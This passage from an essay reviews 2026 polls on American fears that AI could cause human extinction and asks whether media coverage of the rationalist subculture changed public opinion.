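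The two results are compatible, though it would be strange to see a 10% chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity and still worry more about fake videos. Many researchers are probably not firmly committed to the 10% estimate and give it only when asked for a number. The public seems similar. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues.

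This suggests that the rationalists are unusual in how far they act on their belief. Many people now tell pollsters they share it, but far fewer have switched careers, moved across the world or changed how they celebrate the winter holidays because of it. Reporters who visited Berkeley were right to notice that difference, even when they wrongly treated the belief as exotic.

*Politico*'s poll shows how far the belief has spread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks down the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity: 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. The pollsters questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. The wording of the question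 also matters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of people concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about a threat they consider far from "likely", the word Jain used.

The surveys refute the claim that only a Berkeley subculture takes the danger seriously, but they do not show that the forecast is true. Grace and colleagues write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", and their data show why. Researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions describe almost the same thing. The researchers are also not a wholly independent check on the rationalists, since some have presumably read Yudkowsky or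 people he influenced.

The professors' worries about AI also have no bearing on whether the rationalist subculture was a healthy place to live. Geoffrey Hinton's opinion of neural networks is not evidence about who controlled the housing at Leverage. A defender changes the subject by answering a complaint of abuse with the professors' worries, as does a critic who answers those worries by bringing up the group houses.

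### Did the coverage change public opinion?

Fifteen years of cult comparisons haven't kept Americans from worrying about AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that 64% held that view. They described losing control of AI as a danger that was "once the stuff of science fiction" but is now a more pressing concern. Americans might have worried more without the ridicule, though, or most may never have read about the rationalists.

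The attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 came closest to a natural test, since senior officials were telling the whole country that people who feared AI were dangerous ideologues. Forlini noted that opposition to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, citing the 63% in *Politico*'s poll. But that poll was conducted just as the campaign was starting, so it can't show the campaign's effect. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey taken the following weekend, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The administration may have influenced Republicans, or they may already have been less worried.

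These findings are all about AI, and they don't show what the public thinks of effective altruists or rationalists. The closest evidence is a question in *Politico*'s poll about the industry leaders who warn that AI could kill everyone. About half of Americans thought the leaders believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. To measure the effect of the coverage directly, researchers could give two random groups of readers the same article about the danger from AI, add a few paragraphs on polyamory and the solstice to one group's copy, and then ask both groups how worried they were.
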